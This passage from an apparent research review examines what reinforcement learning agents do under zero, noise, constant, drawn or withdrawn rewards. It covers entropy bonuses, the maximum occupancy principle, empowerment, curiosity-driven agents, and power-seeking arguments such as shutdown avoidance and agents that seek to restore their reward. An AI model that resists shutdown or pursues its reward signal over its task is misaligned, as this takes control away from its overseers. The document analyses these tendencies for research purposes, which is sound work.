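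Agents that choose by estimated value need a rule for ties. An agent that always takes the first tied action will repeat it for ever, while one that breaks ties at random follows a random walk. The initial estimates can matter too. Suppose an agent in a single state always takes the action with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate. With zero rewards and initial estimates of 0.05 and 0.03, the first estimate shrinks until it falls below the second, and the agent switches actions. With initial estimates of −0.03 and −0.05, the first rises towards 0, so the agent never tries the other action.

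Ties can also occur among policies that survive equally well, and a very small reward can then decide which one the agent follows. In another test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues rewarded an agent for surviving in an environment of four rooms, each with a food source. Many routes would have kept the agent alive. The team added a food reward 100,000 times smaller than the survival reward, mainly to break the tie, and the agent then spent most of its time at one food source.

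### How noise moves a policy

Zero-mean noise gives every policy the same expected reward, but it still changes the weights. In the simplest case, a policy chooses between two actions, and a single logit θ sets the probability of the first, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The episode lasts one step, and the advantage A is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The policy-gradient update changes θ by ηA(1 − p) if the agent took the first action, and by −ηAp if it took the second. The agent takes the first with probability p, so the expected change is

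ηE[A] × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0

and the variance of the change is

η² × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = η²p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. With a step size of 0.1, the logit typically takes about 400 updates to drift by 1 from an even policy, and around 10,000 if p stays near 0.99. Noise therefore moves the policy away from even odds fairly quickly, but changes it slowly once it strongly favors one action. Over a long run, the agent spends most of its time strongly preferring one action, even though neither is better.

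The agent doesn't settle on one preference for good, at least in this simple model. The logit is a martingale with bounded steps, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game with limited stakes. A standard theorem implies that a martingale like this either converges to a finite value or keeps swinging without limit in both directions. The logit can't converge, because the updates keep moving it at any finite value. So the agent eventually changes its preference, though this may take far longer than any training run.

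A nearly fixed policy also changes slowly when the reward is informative. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy that started badly spent about 8 million iterations almost always making the same poor choice. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) found that noisy rewards can help agents escape when they start with nearly fixed policies. The noise let a modified update escape by a random walk, while none of the methods tested escaped without it.

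A constant reward can cause the same drift if the algorithm lacks a good baseline. With A always equal to +1, the mean and variance above are unchanged. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) explain how the baseline affects the agent's behavior as well as the amount of noise. If the baseline is too low, most advantages are positive, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. If the baseline is too high, the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did, and the policy stays random for longer.

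This matters most under the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that its effect doesn't depend on how the programmer parametrised the policy. The rescaling reverses the result for the logit, whose steps now have a variance proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so they grow near fixed behaviour. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, model this method with equations from population genetics. Their "selection" term pushes the policy towards the action with the higher mean reward. When the means are equal, that term vanishes, leaving random drift and a "mutation" term, proportional to 1 − 2p, that pushes the policy back towards p = 1/2.

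An agent trained with the natural gradient can nonetheless settle permanently on one action. Chung and colleagues trained agents to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline fixed at −1. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs converged on the worse action. They also proved that an agent has a positive probability of choosing that action forever. The proof requires only that the advantage is positive each time the agent chooses the action, so it also covers a constant positive reward with no baseline. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of methods, in which an agent can choose one poor action so many times in a row that it never samples the others again.

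Real training adds other influences. A neural network shares weights across states, so a random change to the policy in one state also changes it in others. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the clipping rules used in language-model training can systematically shift policy entropy even when rewards are random.

### When an entropy bonus counts future randomness

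Many algorithms add a bonus for policy entropy, which can have two very different effects when the reward is zero. PPO implementations usually apply the bonus only to the agent's current choice. The best policy then gives every available action, including a fatal one, the same probability, so the agent wanders. Other algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add the bonus to the return, so the agent also benefits from being able to act randomly later.

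The second version has a simple solution when moves are deterministic, the number of steps is fixed and there is no discount. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest total bonus available from state s with n steps left, and let α be the weight of the bonus. Entropy is easier to measure with natural logarithms here.

1. With no steps left, V₀ = 0.
2. With n steps left, the agent maximises α times its entropy now plus the average value of the states it may enter next. The maximum is Vₙ(s) = α ln Σ exp(Vₙ₋₁(s′)/α), where the sum has one term for each available action and s′ is the state to which that action leads.
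3. Define Nₙ(s) = exp(Vₙ(s)/α). Then N₀ = 1, and Nₙ(s) is the sum of Nₙ₋₁(s′) over the available actions. This is the rule for counting the different sequences of n actions that start from s.
4. So Vₙ(s) = α ln Nₙ(s), and the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the number of sequences that remain open after it.

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. The first ends the episode, leaving a single path of forced "stay" actions. The second allows three actions at each of the next three steps, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths, so the agent chooses it with probability 27/28, or about 96%. An agent with a bonus only on its current action chooses the second door half the time.

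Discounting gives results between these cases. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive a version of the recursion in which the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later choices. In the same example, the agent takes the second door about 94% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 72% at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, the two kinds of bonus are identical.

At the junction from the earlier sections, an agent with ten steps left has 39 possible sequences: 10 go through the left door at some point, 28 go through the right, and one waits throughout. The agent follows each with equal probability, so it avoids the left door with probability 29/39, or 74%, compared with about half for a random walker. But its first action is to wait with probability 35/39, because staying at the junction leaves more sequences open than entering the room does. Unlike an agent with a drawn reward function, this one puts off entering any chamber,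 since each leaves it with only one thing to do.

The bonus can also make behaviour almost completely predictable. An agent that always has nine actions and discounts at γ = 0.99 can collect α ln 9 at each step, for a discounted total of about 220α. It will then choose a fatal action with a probability of roughly e^−217, effectively zero, because dying would lose far more future bonus than the agent could gain by acting more randomly now.

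### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose this kind of objective as a general theory of behaviour, which they call the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). A MOP agent maximises the discounted sum of

αH(action) + βH(next state)

where H(action) is the entropy of its policy in the current state and H(next state) is the entropy of what follows a chosen action. They argue that entropy is the only suitable measure of how widely an agent occupies the space of possible paths, given that rarer paths count for more, the measure is smooth, and contributions add up over time. With β = 0, the principle is exactly the zero-reward problem above. A dead agent has only one action, "stay", so death has a value of 0.

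They tested this in the world with four rooms. Each agent had nine possible moves, lost one unit of energy per step and died when it ran out. A random walker died before seeing much of the world. The MOP agent visited all four rooms, and when its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no randomness. The comparison agent was rewarded for survival and very slightly for food. It lived as long as the MOP agent, even though the researchers made it act at random 45% of the time, but it mostly stayed near one food source.

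Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same contrast in other simulated tasks. In one, a mouse had to lure a cat around an obstacle to reach food. The MOP mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded with +1 for each step alive ran clockwise 90% of the time. In the cart-pole task, the MOP agent swung the pole from side to side instead of holding it upright.

In these small worlds, the computer calculated the best policy from a complete model of the environment, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent would learn by trial and error. The four-legged robot is better evidence. The team trained it with soft actor-critic and a reward of zero throughout. It learned to stay on its feet and walk around, sometimes jumping or spinning. When it also needed energy and started far from the only food source, it went directly there and then wandered more freely.

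A trained agent with an external reward of zero survived and moved purposefully, whereas in the policy-gradient calculation with no bonus, the weights don't change.

### Empowerment and active inference

Empowerment is an older way to make an agent value its options. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines it as the capacity of the information channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. Over n steps, this is the most information that the choice of action sequence could convey through the final observation. If moves are deterministic and the agent observes its state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach in exactly n steps.

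MOP measures how many paths an agent can take, while empowerment measures how many distinguishable outcomes it can reach. Suppose a machine has nine buttons that do nothing. A MOP agent with β = 0 still values the machine for its 9ⁿ possible sequences of n presses. The agent's empowerment there is zero because every sequence has the same result.

From the junction, an agent can reach six places in two steps, so its two-step empowerment there is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. From the room, it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. An agent that always moves to the accessible state with the most two-step empowerment would therefore wait at the junction forever, and anyone who counted its null actions would class it as inactive.

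The simulations show a milder form of this. In the four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' empowerment agent stayed near the middle of a room, where it could reach many places, and went to a food source when its energy ran low. On the cart, it kept the pole near upright, where small pushes have large and predictable effects.

Active inference starts from a description of the states an agent prefers. The agent chooses actions to minimise expected free energy, which is higher when it expects to leave those states or to receive uninformative observations. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that if the agent prefers all living states equally and moves are deterministic, minimising the discounted version of expected free energy is equivalent to maximising a reward that is constant at 1 while the agent is alive and 0 after death.

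*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared all three approaches on a 5 × 5 grid with two food sources that were sometimes empty. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by visiting it. The MOP agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. The researchers adjusted the randomness of the active-inference agent until its lifespan and policy entropy were similar to the MOP agent's, but it made only 3.8 such trips. It stood on a food source 41% of the time, against 26% for the MOP agent. The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, also stayed close to one source.

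Active inference was the safest approach when its policy was nearly deterministic. Its average survival rose from 539 steps at the most random setting to 4,883 at the least random. At the least random setting, however, the agent hardly left one food source, and a different agent occupied the grid most broadly.

The penalty the researchers assigned to death had a large effect. Each step alive adds to the expected free energy, which the agent tries to minimize, so if death has no penalty, dying keeps the total from growing. With a penalty of zero and a fairly random policy, the calculation ranked a nearly starved state above a well-fed one. A constant reward of −1 creates the same problem. The penalty consistent with the agent's stated preferences was about 1,382, which made the agent extremely cautious. The main experiments used 100.

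### Power-seeking, or an objective under another name?

A MOP agent behaves as the power-seeking argument describes. It survives much longer than a random walker and prefers states with more continuations. But power-seeking in that argument is a tendency shared across many different goals, while a MOP agent has the single goal of having many continuations. The entropy bonus rewards options directly, whether or not they are useful for anything else, whereas POWER measures their usefulness for other goals.

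Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested an agent whose bonus was its entropy minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. This bonus is never above zero, and a uniformly random policy achieves zero in every state, dead or alive. The agent walked at random and died very quickly. In a state with nine actions, subtracting the logarithm lowers the bonus for each living step by ln 9, about 2.2. The drive to survive came from the original bonus for living steps, so it is hard to see that drive as something that emerges when an agent has no objective.

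In a related objection to MOP, Kiefer argues that the agent avoids death because the model assigns death zero entropy, whereas the death of a real organism breaks down the boundary between it and its surroundings and raises the entropy of the whole system. An agent that maximised entropy alone should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that the principle contains a hidden constraint that an agent with a set of actions must continue to exist. The objection applies most directly when β is positive. With β = 0, only the agent's own choices count, and the modeller can reasonably decide that a dead agent has none. But if the simulation still offered nine useless buttons after death, the agent would have no reason to stay alive.

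What the agent counts also determines how it treats others. In one of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that restricted a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the agent valued using the lever as an extra action and left the fence open only about half the time, so the pet spent most of its time on one side. With β = 1, the agent also valued the pet's unpredictable movements and almost always left the fence open. The first agent restricted the pet's options to gain one more of its own, which is closer to the everyday meaning of power than survival is.

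Having many options is also different from gaining useful knowledge. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, an agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently switches off a display it could otherwise control with buttons. Agents that maximise long-run empowerment always keep the display. In a separate five-state example, the best MOP policies checked an unknown fact about the environment's dynamics only a third of the time.

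The entropy bonus matters even when it is small. If β = 0 and the reward is zero, changing α multiplies the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. A bonus that hardly affects an agent with an informative reward therefore becomes the agent's whole objective when the reward disappears, although training on a very small bonus may be slow. The size of the bonus does matter when there is a constant penalty. With nine actions and α = 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.22 per step, which is enough to make staying alive worthwhile at a penalty of 0.1 per step but not at a penalty of 1. An experimenter therefore has to remove the bonus from the return to find out what a zero reward does by itself.

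## Agents trained on randomly drawn, constant or withdrawn rewards

Few experiments have given a learning agent a reward that carries no information and recorded what it did. Researchers have studied randomly drawn reward functions much more, because they are an easy way to produce agents with many different goals. Researchers have also used constant rewards as control conditions in imitation learning, and these controls provide some of the most direct evidence.

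### Drawn reward functions in small worlds

A computer can estimate the POWER of every state in a small world by drawing thousands of reward functions, solving the world exactly for each one, and averaging the results. Take a 3 × 3 grid where the agent can stay or move one cell at a time, and draw each cell's reward uniformly between 0 and 1. For a very short-sighted agent (γ close to 0), POWER is the expected highest reward among the cells it can occupy next, including its current one. There are three of these cells from a corner, four from the middle of a side, and five from the centre, so the values are 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. As γ approaches 1, the value for all nine cells approaches 9/10, because the agent can walk to the best cell from anywhere and stay there. In larger mazes, short-sighted agents have the most POWER at junctions, and far-sighted agents have the most near the middle of the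 maze.

An agent may not spend most of its time in the positions with the highest values. On the 3 × 3 grid, a far-sighted agent settles in the cell with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the nine, so it ends up in the centre no more often than in any particular corner. Testing whether randomly drawn rewards change behaviour therefore requires examining the policies.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera randomly generated 10,000 worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. In half of the worlds, they drew rewards between −1 and 1 for a random number of transitions and computed the best policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In the other half, they built the policy by picking one fixed action at random for each state. They then trained simple classifiers to tell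 from a policy's features which method had produced it.

The most useful feature was how often the policy stayed put. Policies that were optimal for a drawn reward function did so less often than policies with randomly picked actions, and they passed through states with more direct exits, as the power-seeking theorems suggest. A policy with randomly picked actions stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, so it gets stuck in many places. An agent with a goal probably stays put less often because it needs only one good place to stop and travels there from the other states.

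The random policies in this comparison also represent an empty reward. Xu and Rivera say their procedure reduces to sampling policies uniformly when the reward function is zero, since every policy is then optimal. So the experiment compares randomly drawn rewards with an empty reward, but only if ties break evenly, which they don't in real learning algorithms. The comparison also leaves out a random walker, which never gets stuck for long because it picks an action at random each time it visits a state. The worlds had no death or shutdown, so the result concerns mobility, not survival.

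The lean towards mobile policies also depended on the guaranteed staying action. When Xu and Rivera randomised the transitions completely and drew 10,000 reward functions, the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times, and they judged the distribution to be roughly uniform. But this test could easily miss a moderate lean, because ten states and four actions allow 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, policies. Ten thousand uniform draws from that many would typically produce some policies twice and only occasionally one three times.

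Xu and Rivera also trained agents in Taxi, a standard test in which a cab on a small grid must pick up and deliver a passenger. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return of each action in each state. Fifty agents received randomly drawn rewards in about 1% of states, and another fifty received them in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. A neural-network classifier could distinguish the two groups.

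The more revealing test used agents that had trained on Taxi's normal reward. Xu and Rivera took each state where such an agent stayed put and, with probability one half, switched its action to one that moved. A classifier that separated reward-trained policies from random ones rated the altered policies as more like reward-trained ones than it rated the originals, even though the change should make a policy worse at any goal that involves staying somewhere. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a forum post on a similar experiment, reports that the opposite change, altering 70 to 80 actions so that the agents got stuck in loops, lowered their ratings.

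Both results would be consistent with a classifier that responds to how much a policy moves rather than to whether it has a goal. Xu and Rivera call their checks inconclusive. Fewer self-loops and more exits are weak evidence of option-seeking in agents trained on uninformative rewards, because random changes can produce them too.

### Drawn rewards in worlds too large to revisit

The forum post also describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in the cart-pole task, where positions and angles vary continuously, so an agent almost never enters exactly the same state twice. If each state has its own independently drawn reward, the agent receives a new random number at almost every step and can't use it to predict the next one. Although the reward function is fixed, it is equivalent to a noise reward for the purposes of learning.

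A drawn reward function therefore sets a learnable goal in a large world only if similar states get similar rewards. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, used three kinds of random function with this sort of structure:

- reaching a randomly chosen state, with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent gets there
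- a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, with random weights
- the output of a small neural network with random weights

They trained a single policy on all three kinds. A second network compressed a sample of states and their rewards into a short code, which the policy took as an input. At test time, the agent received 32 states with their rewards for a new task and had no further training. The tasks included steering a four-legged robot around a maze and using a robot arm in a kitchen. Averaged over all tasks and five training runs, the agent scored 57 out of 100, compared with 24 and 18 for two earlier methods that received 5,120 examples. It did worse than one of these methods on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run at a set velocity, where it scored 20 against 51.

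This is good evidence that agents trained on randomly drawn rewards learn to pursue definite goals. It is also a practical case of retargetability, because changing the 32 examples redirects the same network. The scores measure task success, so they don't show whether the agents stay alive or keep options open along the way. The policy learned from recorded movements rather than its own attempts, which limits it to places the recordings cover.

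Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a drawn reward function for a different purpose. Their environment, SafeLife, is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. An agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells, and the points don't depend on whether it destroys fragile green patterns on the way. To discourage such damage, the team subtracted a penalty:

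R(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

Here Q is the estimated return of an action under one arbitrary extra reward function, which the team got by training a network to compress game screens into a single number. The penalty is large when an action changes the agent's ability to earn this extra reward much more than doing nothing would. It applies to increases as well as decreases, so it also discourages the agent from gaining new abilities.

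The penalty reduced damage on all four tasks, even though it was based on an arbitrary goal. The team trained 18 agents per condition on most tasks. Agents trained with the penalty caused 28% as much damage as ordinary PPO agents on the easiest task, and between 39% and about 75% as much on the other three. They also earned 11% more reward on the one task with unpredictable new cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the achievable return for many goals at once, so a single goal can stand in for the rest.

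That is close to the intuition behind POWER, but other results in the same study don't fit it well. When the extra reward was a random projection of the screen, which is more arbitrary than the output of the compression network, it clearly reduced damage in only one of the four tasks. Using four or eight extra reward functions also did worse than using one, which surprised the team, and they didn't explain it. If damage lowered the value of most goals, averaging over more goals should have made the penalty more reliable.

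With a large enough λ, the agents stopped moving entirely, because doing nothing was the only action certain to have no penalty. Their reward was therefore informative and gave them a strong reason to stay still, though one might expect the same behaviour from an agent whose reward carries no information. The study also trained agents on the arbitrary reward alone for a million steps to estimate Q, but it reports only how well they learned, not what they did.

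### How the sign of a constant reward changes behaviour

The clearest tests of constant rewards come from adversarial imitation learning, which rewards an agent for acting like an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. Some programs use −log(1 − D) as the reward, which is always positive, and others use log D, which is always negative. Fixing D at 0.5 instead of training the discriminator makes the reward a constant of about +0.69 or −0.69 per step.

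Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tried a constant positive reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's usual scoring gives one point per step for staying upright, plus more for moving forward, and episodes stop after 1,000 steps. A robot that balanced on the spot for a full episode would therefore score roughly 1,000. The agent had probably learned little from the constant reward beyond how to avoid falling.

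*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* compares positive and negative rewards in five small gridworlds. The researchers trained three PPO agents per condition and recorded 20 episodes from each. The last column gives the results for a negative reward from a trained discriminator, to show how much the demonstrations added.

| Task | What ends an episode | Success at +0.69 | Success at −0.69 | Success with learned negative reward |
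|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors (only red counts) | 0% | 38% | 93% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door (counts only after the red one) | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| DistShift | Touching the goal or lava | 0% | 65% | 85% |

In the empty room, changing the constant reward from positive to negative raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The negative constant made agents look for the nearest way out, and the only way out of that room was the goal. With four doors, they succeeded about as often as they would by opening the closest door. The paper's text gives exactly that rate, 25%, but its table gives 38%. In RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is to ignore the red door, no agent succeeded.

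DoorKey shows the limits of this effect. An agent has to find a key, unlock a door and cross a second room before it can discover that reaching the exit ends the episode. Until then, every attempt runs to the time limit and collects the same total, so the reward is saturated. The 25% success rate may therefore come from one training run that found the exit by luck while the others didn't. The published spread of ±43 points doesn't show whether this happened, because any set of success-or-failure outcomes with 25% successes has that spread.

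The zero success rates under the positive constant reward are harder to interpret. A random walker in the empty room would reach the goal in some episodes, so the complete lack of successes suggests that the agents had learned to avoid it. They may have explored everywhere except the goal or turned round on the spot, and success rates don't distinguish these behaviours. Either way, they avoided ending the episode because each extra step increased their reward. Survival was therefore a direct objective, so this result isn't an example of the power-seeking regularity.

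The sign of a reward can also affect behaviour more than the information the reward carries. Jena and colleagues consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step away from completing the task can finish and collect R once, or it can alternate for ever between a useless action and an expert one, collecting R at every second step, starting with the next. With discount factor γ, the second plan is worth γ/(1 − γ²) times R, which is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 50 times as much. Kostrikov and colleagues saw a failure of this kind with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for or push blocks. With an always-positive reward, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

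Their remedy was to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming it is 0 as programs normally do. The arm then learned the tasks quickly. But this method treats all endings as the same state, so it helps less when an episode can end in several ways. In tests by Jena and colleagues, it succeeded in only 26% of GoToDoor episodes, against 97% for a reward that could be positive or negative. Even that kind of reward can act like a negative constant for a while. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so early rewards are mostly negative and agents commonly learn to end their episodes early.

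### When the reward stops after training

Training code uses rewards to compute updates, but an ordinary policy network never receives them as inputs. Switching off the reward after freezing the weights therefore doesn't change how the agent behaves. Policies that take reward information as an input are an exception. Giving Frans and colleagues' agent a new set of examples, all with a reward of 0, might change its behaviour at once without any training.

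If training continues after the reward stops, much depends on the critic, the network that estimates the return from each state. Its estimates at first still reflect the old rewards. Suppose a corridor ends in a coin that was worth 1 and that ends the episode, with γ = 0.99. The critic has learned a value of 1 for the cell next to the coin, 0.99 for the cell before it, and about 0.98 for the one before that. Many algorithms judge a single step by adding its reward to γ times the value of the next cell and subtracting the value of the current one. Once the coin is worth nothing, the results are:

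| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the cell next to the coin | 0.99 × 1 − 0.99 | 0 |
| Take the coin | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Turn back instead of taking it | 0.99 × 0.99 − 1 | −0.02 |

By the critic's estimates, approaching the coin is still as good as before, but taking it is now much worse than turning back. An agent that learns from these estimates should keep walking up to the coin and then stay beside it. The cause would be the outdated estimates, though an observer might conclude that the agent was avoiding the end of the episode to keep its options open. The effect would fade as the critic's values fell towards zero, which could take many visits because each one lowers them by only a percent or two.

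Algorithms that wait for the whole return before updating behave differently. Every return is now 0, so every action falls short of the critic's old estimate by the same amount. The average update is zero, but individual updates are as large as if the reward were noise, and the policy drifts until the critic learns to predict 0. Many programs also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which turns the critic's small remaining errors into full-sized updates and can keep the drift going. An entropy bonus in the return would eventually become the agent's only objective. These predictions follow from the update rules and still need a direct test, which would stop the reward partway through training and compare these agents with frozen copies.

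### CoinRun, and whether agents pursue their reward

The CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramar use as their main example, is the best-known evidence that learned behaviour can continue after its original target is gone. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents kept running to the end of the level. They crossed the level as skilfully as before, even though the end no longer offered a reward.

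A random walker would not reliably cross a level full of obstacles, so the experiment rules out wandering. It isn't evidence of power-seeking, because the agent never had to choose between the end of the level and a wider set of options. It also doesn't show whether the agent had learned a goal, such as reaching the end of the level, or something closer to a habit, such as continuing to move right. Both fit what the agents did, but levels that end on the left could separate them. The distinction matters for Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which applies only to agents that have learned a goal. An agent with a habit of moving right has no reason to avoid shutdown unless the shutdown switch is on its left.

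CoinRun illustrates a more general argument that a reward can shape a policy without becoming what the policy pursues. In a policy-gradient update, the reward affects only the size and direction of a change to the weights. The change strengthens whatever inside the network led to the action, such as recognition of a wall, a coin or a familiar stretch of floor. The update doesn't require the network to represent the reward itself. When two such cues always occur together in training, the reward is the same whichever one the network relies on, so it can't favour the intended one. Krakovna and Kramar accept this point, and their proof doesn't assume that the agent pursues the reward it was trained on.

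One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge on the policy with the highest return. This guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which agents in large or dangerous worlds never do. An agent that has never found a coin away from the end of the level can't learn from its reward that such a coin is worth taking.

A better objection is that more capable agents may understand how their reward is produced. For such an agent, choosing whatever leads to reward will do at least as well in training as completing the task, and better wherever the two differ. Training on many cases where they differ should favour the reward-seeking policy. This seems right, but it requires an agent that can represent its own training process, which the small networks in the experiments above almost certainly couldn't do.

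When the reward stops, an agent that pursues its task, or merely follows a habit, should carry on as before for as long as its weights stay the same. An agent that pursues the reward, and can tell that it has stopped, might search for a way to restore it even if its weights are frozen. Neither prediction applies to an agent trained from the start on a reward that carried no information, in episodes of fixed length, because no behaviour ever earned it more reward than any other.

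## Agents driven only by curiosity

Some agents receive no reward from their environment, but their own software computes one that varies with outcomes. The best-studied example is a curiosity reward, which is higher when the agent fails to predict what happens next. Even in a game that gives it no points, such an agent gets more reward in a strange room than in a familiar one. Because this reward is informative, the agent's behaviour doesn't show what an agent would do under a constant or noise reward. It does show how much activity and avoidance of death can come from a reward that wasn't designed to produce either.

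### How a prediction error becomes a reward

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) presents a design that later studies commonly use as a baseline. Each time an action a takes the agent from screen s to screen s′, the program performs five steps.

1. A feature network converts both screens into short lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model predicts from the two lists which action the agent took. Its errors train the feature network, which therefore learns to keep the details that reveal the action.
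3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a.
4. The agent receives the squared error of that prediction as its reward, r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale.
5. The forward model trains on the same transition, which makes its error smaller next time.

The last step makes the reward fade in familiar places. If each visit cut the squared error by 10%, the reward for a place would fall to about a tenth of its original value after 22 visits. The agent then gets more reward by going elsewhere, so its goal keeps changing as long as there is something left to learn.

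The feature network is needed because raw pixels contain too much irrelevant detail. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would stay curious about the leaves forever. The inverse model doesn't train the features to represent the leaves, because they carry no information about the agent's actions.

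*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, finds four elements that recur in this tradition: a predictor of the environment that can learn, updates to that predictor during the interaction, a reward based on the system's improvement, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. A random walker has none of them. Pathak and colleagues' design lacks only the third, because it rewards prediction error itself rather than improvement. An agent can therefore keep earning reward from something that stays unpredictable, even when its predictions are not improving.

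### Doom and Mario without a score

Pathak and colleagues first tested whether curiosity alone makes an agent explore. In a nine-room map based on the game Doom, agents with no reward from the game learned to follow corridors and walk between rooms. They often crossed the whole map within an episode of 2,100 steps, although the shortest route to the farthest rooms took more than 250 steps. Agents acting at random often got stuck against a wall.

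In Super Mario Bros., curious agents crossed more than 30% of the first level. They learned to dodge and kill enemies, although they received no direct reward for it. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped them, because jumping it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that always fell in received no sign that anything lay beyond the pit.

The same study includes one of the few direct comparisons between an informative reward and a noise reward. In a Doom task with a single reward for reaching a goal 270 steps away, the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian noise, trying a range of settings. The curious agents learned to reach the goal every time, while the noise-trained agents and those without curiosity never reached it. A changing reward evidently did not help unless it carried information. The test recorded only whether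 agents reached the goal, so the noise-trained agents may have frozen, wandered, or done some of each.

Pathak and colleagues also found that agents can perform worse after their curiosity reward runs out. Agents trained on Mario's first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After another 1.5 million iterations of curiosity training on the third level, the average fell to 98. The agents had met an obstacle they couldn't pass and had already learned to predict everything before it, so almost no reward remained. The same amount of extra training on the second level raised the average from 32 to 466, so extra training was probably not harmful in itself.

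The researchers compare this decline to boredom. A more mechanical explanation is that the small remaining prediction errors changed the policy much as a noise reward would, and there was no reward left to restore the habits it lost. The experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism, but it is close to the missing test in which a reward stops partway through training. The agents got worse at moving through the level and showed no sign of a general drive to keep going.

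### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents trained without the game's score and without any signal that an episode had ended. The team used the score only afterwards, to compare the agents with one that acted at random.

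They also varied the features. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Inverse-dynamics features, which the earlier design used, worked well in most games, and so did random features, which come from a network whose random weights never change. Random features lose some information, but they give the forward model a fixed target to learn.

Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored the random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features outscored it in 70%. An appendix gives the figures as about 71% and 67% for most of training. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than the random agent.

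A high score here means that seeking novelty happened to earn points. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Each hit removes a brick and makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the curious agent keeps hitting bricks, which earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to lead players from one new thing to the next, which would make curiosity raise the score more often in games than in environments not designed to be interesting.

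With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot began to walk, and another agent learned to hit two balls with a paddle.

When one curious agent controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned. It began cycling through random background colours, and the agent's policy broke down. In ordinary Pong against the computer, episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play rather than trying to win.

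These agents clearly did more than freeze or wander. The harder question is why they stayed alive.

### Death as a trip back to the start

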